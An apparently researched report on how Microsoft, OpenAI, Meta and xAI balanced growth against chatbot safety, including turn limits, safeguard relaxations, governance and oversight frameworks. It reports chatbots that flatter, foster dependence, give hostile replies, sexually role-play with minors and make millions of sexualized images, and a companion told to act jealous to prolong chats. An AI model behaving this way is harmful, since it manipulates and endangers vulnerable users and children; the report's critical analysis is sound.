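On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the limit would inconvenience few people, but they don't measure how often long conversations went wrong. One percent can also be a large number of conversations. ITPro's *Bing exceeds 100m daily users in AI-driven surge* reports 45 million chats in about a month, at roughly three per session, which is about 15 million sessions. One percent of those would be 150,000 very long sessions.

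Microsoft began raising the limit four days later.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

When Microsoft first raised the limit, to 6 turns, it cited feedback from many users who wanted longer chats and usage data suggesting that 6 turns would cover most people's normal use. It described the original problems as "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically have found. Microsoft raised the limit to 8 turns without a blog post, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023). Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) quotes the marketing executive Yusuf Mehdi, who wrote when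 the limit reached 10 that engineers' steady progress on quality gave the company confidence to expand. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that the company tested the increase to 20 before confirming it.

Microsoft staged the change well, taking small steps and keeping the ability to reverse any of them within hours by changing a number on its servers. This kind of harm also shows quickly, because people tend to post threats they get from a search engine. The increases up to 10 turns were easy to justify, because Microsoft had found the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions.

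The increase to 15 turns, which Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates to 14 March, needed better evidence. Less than four weeks after the first limit, it allowed conversations long enough to reach the point where the trouble had begun. If the danger is concentrated in late turns, a run of safe increases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Suppose Bing gave one hostile reply per 100,000 turns up to the fourteenth turn, and one per 1,000 after that. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 would add one hostile reply for every 20,000 conversations that used the full allowance, while raising it from 15 to 20 would add one for every 200.

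Microsoft could have simulated conversations of 10, 15 and 20 turns before each increase in the limit. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023), published in April, describes how experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful. An AI agent then played the user, and GPT-4 labeled the results under guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. If Microsoft ran these simulations before raising the limit, it published no results. The April document still names the turn limit as the remedy for what it calls "conversational drift" and says that Microsoft was evaluating other approaches. Microsoft (2024) repeated this almost word for word the following February, long after it had raised the limit to 30. So the public never learned what had replaced the stricter limit, or what result would have brought it back. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa,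 2023) also notes that Microsoft had opened the chatbot to everyone about a month before the June increase, which meant that far more people could have the longer conversations.

### OpenAI's relaxation in late 2025

OpenAI had more evidence than Microsoft when it began to loosen its safeguards, but the harms it was dealing with take longer to appear. In September 2025 it began sending individual sensitive messages to more careful models, according to a statement by Turley that Willison reproduced. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries present this as a concession to users who found the safer model cold. Customers could soon choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality.

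OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October. The company reported an estimated 65 percent cut in bad mental health answers relative to the August version of GPT-5, and a cut of about 80 percent in answers that might encourage emotional reliance. Clinicians who graded answers to difficult conversations found smaller improvements over GPT-4o: 39 percent fewer undesired answers on mental health, 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance and 52 percent fewer on suicide and self-harm. The two sets of figures use different conversations and different older models, so they need not match. By the clinicians' grading, though, the new model still gave about three-fifths as many undesired answers as GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations.

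These figures measure the model's answers, not what happened to the people who received them. Starting with the answers is reasonable, since the company controls them. But the updated model had been in use for less than two weeks when Altman said the problem was under control, too short a time to see whether fewer people were having breakdowns.

OpenAI was also worried about growth. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a warning to staff that linked to the goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI had also used the "Code Orange" label in the spring for its effort to fix sycophancy, according to Schechner and colleagues. Neither newspaper's account mentions a comparable target for reducing harm.

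A 5 percent rise in use would hardly matter by itself. If the rate of bad answers had fallen by 65 percent, 5 percent more conversations would still leave the total number of bad answers 63 percent lower. How the company gets the extra users matters much more, because making the chatbot warmer could raise the rate again.

The more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released in November, did worse on difficult test conversations than the 3 October version. The share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 5.6 to 11.7 percent on mental health and from 1.4 to 5.5 percent on emotional reliance. OpenAI called these declines slight at release. If answers in real use had worsened in the same proportion, the 65 percent improvement on mental health would have shrunk to about 27 percent. The actual decline was probably smaller, since early A/B measurements did not show one on mental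 health.

OpenAI said it would keep measuring after launch to decide whether it needed further safeguards, such as sending more conversations to safer models. This is a better plan for responding to bad results than Microsoft published, but it lacks a threshold for acting. For instance, OpenAI could have committed to withdrawing the warmer personality if bad answers in real use rose more than 10% above the 3 October level.

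In early December Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on the LM Arena leaderboard. He told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He wrote in a memo that the first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". These signals included users' choices between side-by-side responses. LUPO, the training method that had helped make GPT-4o popular and sycophantic, used those choices. Altman also wanted more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Some doctors suspect this worsens users' mental health problems.

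An OpenAI spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. It did not say in either statement how much weight user feedback gets or who decides when experts and users disagree. OpenAI also had expert testers in April 2025, and it overruled them. The more important difference by December was its tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which would at least show any decline.

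OpenAI's later results are fairly reassuring. GPT-5.2, released within days of the memo, scored better than GPT-5.1 on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before Altman wrote the memo. GPT-5.3 Instant, from March 2026, is a better check. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says the update "directly reflects user feedback" and reduces unnecessary caveats. For this launch, OpenAI also introduced tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. The table shows the share of answers in these conversations that broke OpenAI's policies, calculated from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026).

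| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 5.5% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 4.8% | 0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.8% | 1.5% | 8.9% |

The failure rate for emotional reliance fell, and that is where damage would most likely appear if the code red had pushed OpenAI back toward a model that fosters dependence. On a separate set of fixed, difficult prompts, self-harm failures rose from 7.7 to 10.5 percent, though OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm answers when it tested the model with real users. The system card has no sycophancy test, which would have been the most direct check on the effects of training on user signals.

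### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's restrictions on erotic content also stemmed from an early warning. Around 2020, many users of Replika, the companion app that had worried Gretchen Krueger, formed romantic attachments to their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

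In February 2025, OpenAI changed its Model Spec to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025). In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations with verified adults from December. He argued that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". This is a serious argument, since refusing lawful material to hundreds of millions of adults also has a downside. Altman had commercial reasons too. He suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

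Altman made the announcement without warning his staff, hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing. The company told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it would ask this council how erotica might affect users, so it had announced the change and a launch date before measuring the harm. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the plan. Its members expected erotic chats to foster unhealthy dependence and minors to find ways to access them, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

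OpenAI planned to replace the ban with an age check. It was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18, and anyone it was unsure about would get the version for minors until they proved their age. That default wouldn't catch minors whom the system confidently mistook for adults. The Decoder reports that the system at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would let in 12 million of them. OpenAI could lower the error rate by requiring more certainty before treating someone as an adult, but it would then have to ask many more adults for proof.

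OpenAI had already loosened part of the restriction by then. Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 reports that the Instant version refused fewer requests for sexualized text, at a time when age prediction had only begun to roll out. OpenAI said the change made no material difference to users it knew to be minors, who had extra protections. It could not give that assurance about minors it had not identified, whom the age check was meant to find. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant failed on 13.4 percent of prompts designed to draw out forbidden sexual content, up from 7.4 percent, and OpenAI relied on separate filters in ChatGPT to catch these failures.

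In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode without setting a new date, and by the end of the month it had shelved the plan indefinitely, according to the Financial Times and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had struggled to make models produce lawful erotica reliably, because training on sexual material also led to scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and preferred a combined chatbot and coding assistant for businesses. In the same week that it shelved adult mode, OpenAI also shut down Sora, which used a lot of computing power and brought in little revenue.

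Safety problems probably explain most of the delay. OpenAI could not launch in December or in the first quarter without a working age check, and it had not solved the filtering problem. Safety problems are a weaker explanation for the decision to stop. The council's unanimous opposition in January did not change the company's plans, and in early March OpenAI said mainly that it wanted to focus on other products, with internal concerns and technical difficulties as further reasons. It dropped the feature only once investors were questioning it and the company was cutting other consumer projects.

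The two explanations also overlap. Investors feared for OpenAI's reputation because of the danger to minors and vulnerable users, at a time when the company faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Even a small upside might have justified launching if the age check had worked and the council had approved. If erotica had promised billions in revenue, OpenAI might well have kept working on the age check and launched over the council's objections. This judgment is based on press reports with unnamed sources, and safety staff may have had more influence inside OpenAI than they appear to have had.

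OpenAI said it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch ChatGPT's adult content option. The company could start with a few thousand adults who have proved their age with identity documents, give a random half of them access, and compare the two groups' emotional reliance after several months. The option still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

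Meanwhile, OpenAI has put age prediction to a safer use. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it detects as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. If the system misses a teenager, that teenager now gets the ordinary ChatGPT instead of an erotic one. But *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the teen version's safeguards did not work as promised when the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media tested them. Before reviving adult mode, OpenAI would therefore need to show that it can identify minors and protect those it identifies.

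## Disputes between growth and safety staff at Meta and xAI

In 2020, Facebook staff found a way to show people fewer objectionable posts, but the change also led people to open Facebook less often. The company left an unusually clear record of how it chose between the two. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI later had similar disputes over chatbots, but it is harder to establish how much usage figures influenced those decisions.

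### Facebook's news feed experiments in 2020

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments that staff called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to answer "bad" for the posts that reached the most people. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and used it to rank those posts lower in people's feeds.

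People then saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this measure, which Facebook calls "sessions". Staff wrote in an internal summary that the results were good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team's next version demoted more posts, but each less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the earlier version had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and it won approval.

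Demoting more posts can prevent fewer views if each post is demoted less. Suppose each bad post would otherwise get a million views. Halving the views of 100 such posts removes 50 million views, while cutting the views of 200 by a tenth removes 20 million.

In effect, Facebook used sessions as the guardrail metric for a safety change. It seems to have tolerated almost no drop in sessions, since it approved the version that did not reduce visits. Under a rule like that, the harmful posts that bring the most people back are the hardest to demote.

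Roose and colleagues do not report how far sessions fell, so outsiders cannot judge whether Facebook gave up a large safety gain to avoid a tiny loss. The fall is also hard to interpret, because people may have found the new feed dull or may have had less to be angry about. A longer test might have shown whether visits recovered once people got used to a calmer feed. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified in a later lawsuit against Meta, said that very short experiments were common at the company, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

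A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. This is compatible with the internal summary, which mentions sessions but does not rule out other reasons. Facebook also sometimes put safety first without knowing what it would lose by doing so. After the November 2020 election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to an emergency change that favored reliable news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep it, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said it had always been temporary.

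Executives also turned down safety proposals for reasons other than usage. One proposal would have notified people who had interacted with false news. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed it because they feared it would mostly notify people who had shared stories from right-wing websites. Rosen denied this and said the tool had worked less well than the company hoped.

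Zuckerberg later conceded in a deposition that time spent had been one of Meta's major goals, but said the company had focused on other metrics since 2017 (Lee, 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). Sessions are a different metric, but Meta's staff linked them to time spent. An internal presentation from May 2020 has an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". A company that stops setting targets for time spent can therefore create much the same pressure by setting targets for sessions.

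### What Meta's staff warned about its chatbots

Meta released AI companions, chatbots designed to keep people company, in early 2024. About a month earlier, New Mexico's attorney general had sued the company over dangers to children on Facebook and Instagram. The state obtained internal messages about the chatbots through the case and filed them in January 2026. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes these messages.

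Safety staff at Meta worried that adults would create underage characters for romantic role-play and that minors would have romantic or sexual conversations with the chatbots. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults underage romantic characters was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters. Nick Clegg, who was head of global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual conversations could become the main way teenagers used the companions. If he was right, high usage among teenagers would have been a sign of the problem staff were warning about.

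Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with part of this. In February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance, and to block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens". But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to explain its approach in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March, two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls for the chatbots. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the AI off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, citing Zuckerberg's decision. According to the messages, staff were also working on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

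Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even the documents it had selected showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic ones. The February message supports him on both points. But those limits did not rule out non-explicit romantic conversations with minors, and it is unclear whether they protected older teenagers at all. In his reply, Stone also did not explain why Zuckerberg rejected parental controls.

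Either Meta never fully applied the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly wanted for its chatbots, or they were easy to get around. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots included sexualized underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. In August, Reuters reported that Meta's chatbot guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Meta told Reuters the document had been in error, while a representative told Engadget the passages were hypothetical examples and not actual policy. None of these reports shows how many children had such conversations, so they give no incident rate to compare with the chatbots' usage.

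The messages are strong evidence that staff objected, because staff wrote them at the time and were not trying to win a lawsuit over chatbots. They are weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg thought, since other people were describing his views and the state's filing included nothing he had written himself. They are weaker still as evidence that he was pursuing growth, because the messages Reuters described include no usage measures, and the reasons given for his position are choice and opposition to censorship.

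Judging by his deposition, Zuckerberg also expected critics to prove harm before he would restrict a feature. He had lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that altered faces in ways that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he had not found the "anecdotal examples" convincing as clear evidence that the filters would be harmful. A leader who applies that standard will reject many warnings about new products, even if he doesn't care about growth, because better evidence of harm has not had time to accumulate.

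### The removal of teen access and the New Mexico case

On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. It made the announcement in an update to an October blog post, days before the New Mexico trial (Fortune, 2026). A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta was already developing new characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build parental controls twice.

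That is a sensible engineering reason for not adding controls to the old characters. It does not explain why teenagers kept their access after the Reuters report in August, or after Meta announced in October that it would build the controls. The trial may have affected the timing, but a pause shortly before a trial is only circumstantial evidence of that. Meta's lawyers had also tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

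One set of test results presented during the trial was for a product that Meta never released. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported the failure in February. Companies run such tests to find faults before release, so the results partly count in Meta's favor. They would be more damaging if Meta knew that the chatbots it did release had the same faults.

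The internal findings about Instagram are harder for Meta to dismiss, because people were already using the features. In June 2019, the company's tests found that users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar ones. Of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", 26 percent belonged to teenagers. The judgment gives no equivalent figure for ordinary adults, so the 26 percent figure does not show that Instagram recommended more teenagers to groomers than to other people. In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. The 80 percent figure is more useful for deciding what to fix, because it shows which feature to restrict first.

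An internal Meta presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviors associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it so late that they were probably losing sleep. Meta could have used figures like these to set a guardrail on the share of teenagers who used Instagram late at night.

The jury reached its verdict on 24 March 2026. Lee reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* that jurors considered whether executives had misled users about safety and whether Meta had failed to disclose what it knew. They found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would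 not have used it if they had been, so the number of violations is not a count of children who suffered abuse or illness.

On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. Meta's experts had argued that research does not definitively show that social media causes mental illness, but he found their approach too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole.

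Only a small part of the ruling concerns chatbots. In it, the judge observed that Meta had spent much of the case describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended. He concluded that Meta should have expected misuse, and ordered it to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots. He did not address in this part who rejected parental controls or why.

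The judge did not order changes to endless scrolling or videos that play automatically, partly because changing them at Meta alone could unreasonably damage its ability to compete. But for five years, Meta may not weaken the protections he set for teenagers' accounts unless the state or the court agrees. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the safeguards would apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta said it would appeal. The company said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

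### xAI and "user active seconds"

Pressure to increase usage is better documented at xAI than at Meta. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network xAI owned. After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices, pressing staff to make its chatbot, Grok, more popular. Two people said that in meeting after meeting he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking with Grok.

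Within weeks of Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. In instructions that The Post obtained and verified, xAI told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions were to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. These documents are the strongest evidence in the xAI case that the company designed a product to prolong conversations, since they do not depend on anyone's memory. They do not show whether Musk wrote or approved the instructions.

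xAI also loosened its rules on sexual material. It had originally told staff who labeled data to skip such material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 the rule had changed, according to two people. A worker on the image generator, who was told that labeling AI-generated nudes was fine, often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

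Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three members, according to two people who spoke to the Post, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That team worked on preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size doesn't show how many people worked on image abuse. But a small group of senior leaders handled product safety, AI safety and Grok's behavior, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

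That month, xAI built its image editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph of a real person. On 31 December, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children in photographs.

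The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok made | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
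| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The estimates are compatible, because the center covered two more days and counted men and children as well as women. Musk had sued the center in 2023 over earlier research on X, so a newspaper's separate figure in the millions is useful corroboration. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images sampled for the larger estimate were sexualized. With a random sample of that size, chance would move the 65 percent by less than one percentage point. The definition matters far more, because the center counted any image of a person in revealing clothing such as swimwear. Some of the people shown may have consented or may not have been real.

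The center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days. This estimate is based on 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that the company immediately fixes any bug that someone exploits. The center's estimate included sexualized images of clothed children, so his statement does not contradict it. Neither he nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions.

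### The restrictions, the investigations and the rise in downloads

X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images but led critics to accuse the company of charging for abuse. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The separate Grok app and website continued to produce sexual images. xAI said it would block such images in the app where they were illegal, but the Post found that users in the United States could still make them.

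By 16 January, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had banned Grok, and Britain and Canada had begun investigations, according to *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* (Landers, Cuevas and Craig). California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations. xAI then began recruiting more safety staff, including people to build models that detect abusive content.

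Meanwhile, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than over the same dates in December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, did not mention the images when he said that a surge of traffic over four days in early January had produced the highest engagement in the network's history.

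The download figure compares two periods that differed in many other ways, so looser rules may not have caused this growth. News coverage of the scandal introduced Grok to people who had never heard of it, and Musk was promoting a new model at the time. People may also install more apps in early January than in early December. If downloads of all AI apps had risen by 30 percent, Grok's gain relative to its rivals would have been only about 32 percent.

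The timing is also a poor match. xAI had been loosening its rules since the middle of 2025, and for 12 of the 19 days in January, X was already restricting who could make images. People did not need the app to make images on X. The restrictions on X were a safeguard, but they may have increased downloads of the app, which had not restricted the feature.

Comparing Grok's daily downloads before and after 8 January with those of rival apps would give a better answer, though the effect of the publicity would still be hard to separate from that of the rules. Only an A/B test of the rules could separate them, and no responsible company would run one with images like these. The 72 percent figure does show that the scandal did not immediately drive new users away, so a manager who watched only downloads would have seen no reason to stop.

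### What the cases can and cannot prove about motive

Outsiders know about these disputes because employees leaked documents or a state sued, so they cannot tell from the record how often leaders overrule their safety staff. Suppose the leaders of two companies both overrule their safety staff 100 times, and one in 20 of those decisions ends in a scandal. Outsiders would see five scandals at each company, even if leaders at one had accepted 900 of 1,000 objections to launches (90%) and leaders at the other only 25 of 125 (20%).

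The available record can also be incomplete in ways that help the company. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that New Mexico accused Meta of refusing to fully hand over its chatbot records, and that Meta replied that they were irrelevant. The missing records could contain a growth target that explains why Meta rejected parental controls, or a careful safety argument against them.

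Facebook's experiments provide the best evidence of motive because staff wrote at the time that they tried another approach after sessions fell. However, the summary covers only the team's reasons for changing the model, and the executives who approved the weaker version may also have had others. At xAI, Musk wanted people to spend more time with Grok, and the company loosened its rules during the same months. Former employees connect the two, and the companions' instructions support their account. For the image tools, though, no published document shows anyone at xAI weighing the warnings against expected usage. Musk had also long liked crude jokes and had marketed Grok as edgy from the start, so he might have wanted looser rules even if they had attracted no users.

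The case for a growth motive is weakest for Meta's chatbots. It is reasonable to suspect one, because parental controls would probably have reduced use by teenagers and Zuckerberg had set usage goals before. OpenAI's growth targets raise a similar suspicion about its decision to loosen safeguards in late 2025. Such targets show that leaders had a reason to favor growth, but they don't prove that leaders made a particular decision for that reason.

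New Mexico's public nuisance law requires the state to show that a company acted knowingly, but not that it put growth first. Leaders' knowledge is often easier to establish than their motives. Under this standard, the important facts are that Meta's head of child safety policy objected in writing in January 2024, and that teenagers could still use the company's chatbot companions two years later without the parental controls staff had requested.

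## Keeping the decision independent of commercial pressure

Staff at OpenAI and Meta raised concerns early, but the people who made the final decision also had to consider growth. Companies can protect such decisions from commercial pressure in several ways, including setting thresholds in advance and inviting outside reviewers. The large AI companies already use most of these protections against catastrophes such as biological attacks, but seldom for an update that changes a chatbot's tone.

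### Thresholds and what they leave out

When a company sets a threshold before it has any results, nobody knows which product will be blocked, so fewer people have a reason to argue for a lenient threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

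OpenAI published this version of the framework nine days before it launched HH, the sycophantic update of GPT-4o. The framework would almost certainly not have applied to HH, because it generally covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. HH was more flattering, but it was no better at tasks such as hacking. The framework also covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, so it is poorly suited to dependence that grows over months.

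Even within its scope, the framework leaves room for judgment. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a level, but it then weighs all the evidence because a test can be faulty. The framework also calls for a measure of how well each safeguard works and a minimum score. When OpenAI cleared its GPT-6 Astra model for release in September 2026, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not give the minimum score, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company set it before or after seeing the result.

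### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

For a model covered by OpenAI's framework, staff first write a report on its capabilities. If the model has reached a threshold, they write another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can ask for more tests or recommend release, a narrower release, or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and reverse the decision.

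Under this procedure, people outside the product team see written evidence, and one person is clearly responsible for the decision. OpenAI also promises to record the group's reasoning and to give employees a summary on request, with some limits for sensitive information.

But the chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, so someone who often opposes launches can be replaced without being dismissed. The group also cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice, because the framework lets leadership decide without it and rules out any power to "filibuster". A company may need this rule to release an urgent fix before a committee can meet, but it also means that an unfinished review does not automatically hold a release. The committees that oversee clinical trials are more independent of the people they advise, because their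 members come from outside the company.

The board committee is the strongest check on paper because its members do not run launches and it can overrule the chief executive. But the framework does not require its approval before a release. HH reached all users in two days, so the committee would have had to learn of the testers' doubts and act within hours.

The group also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. The company reportedly described this as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*,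 points out that the newspaper and the company agree on the new arrangement but differ over what to call it. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner, but may also find it harder to oppose a launch their colleagues have worked on.

### Authority to stop, written reasons and pay

OpenAI has given safety staff a clear power to stop some training and testing of its more capable models. Automated monitors watch the training and testing that involve tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

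Under this rule, a company pauses when it is uncertain, rather than launching as happened with HH. A company could apply the same default to product updates. If a tester objected, the rollout would stay at its current stage for up to five working days, until someone outside the product team had examined the objection. The power to pause a release is useful only if the people who hold it learn about problems, and monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic has had gaps. Staff must also feel able to use that power. If a head of safety has not stopped a release in two years, the releases may all have been good, or the head of safety may be unable to stop one in practice. An internal list of objections and their outcomes would help the board tell which.

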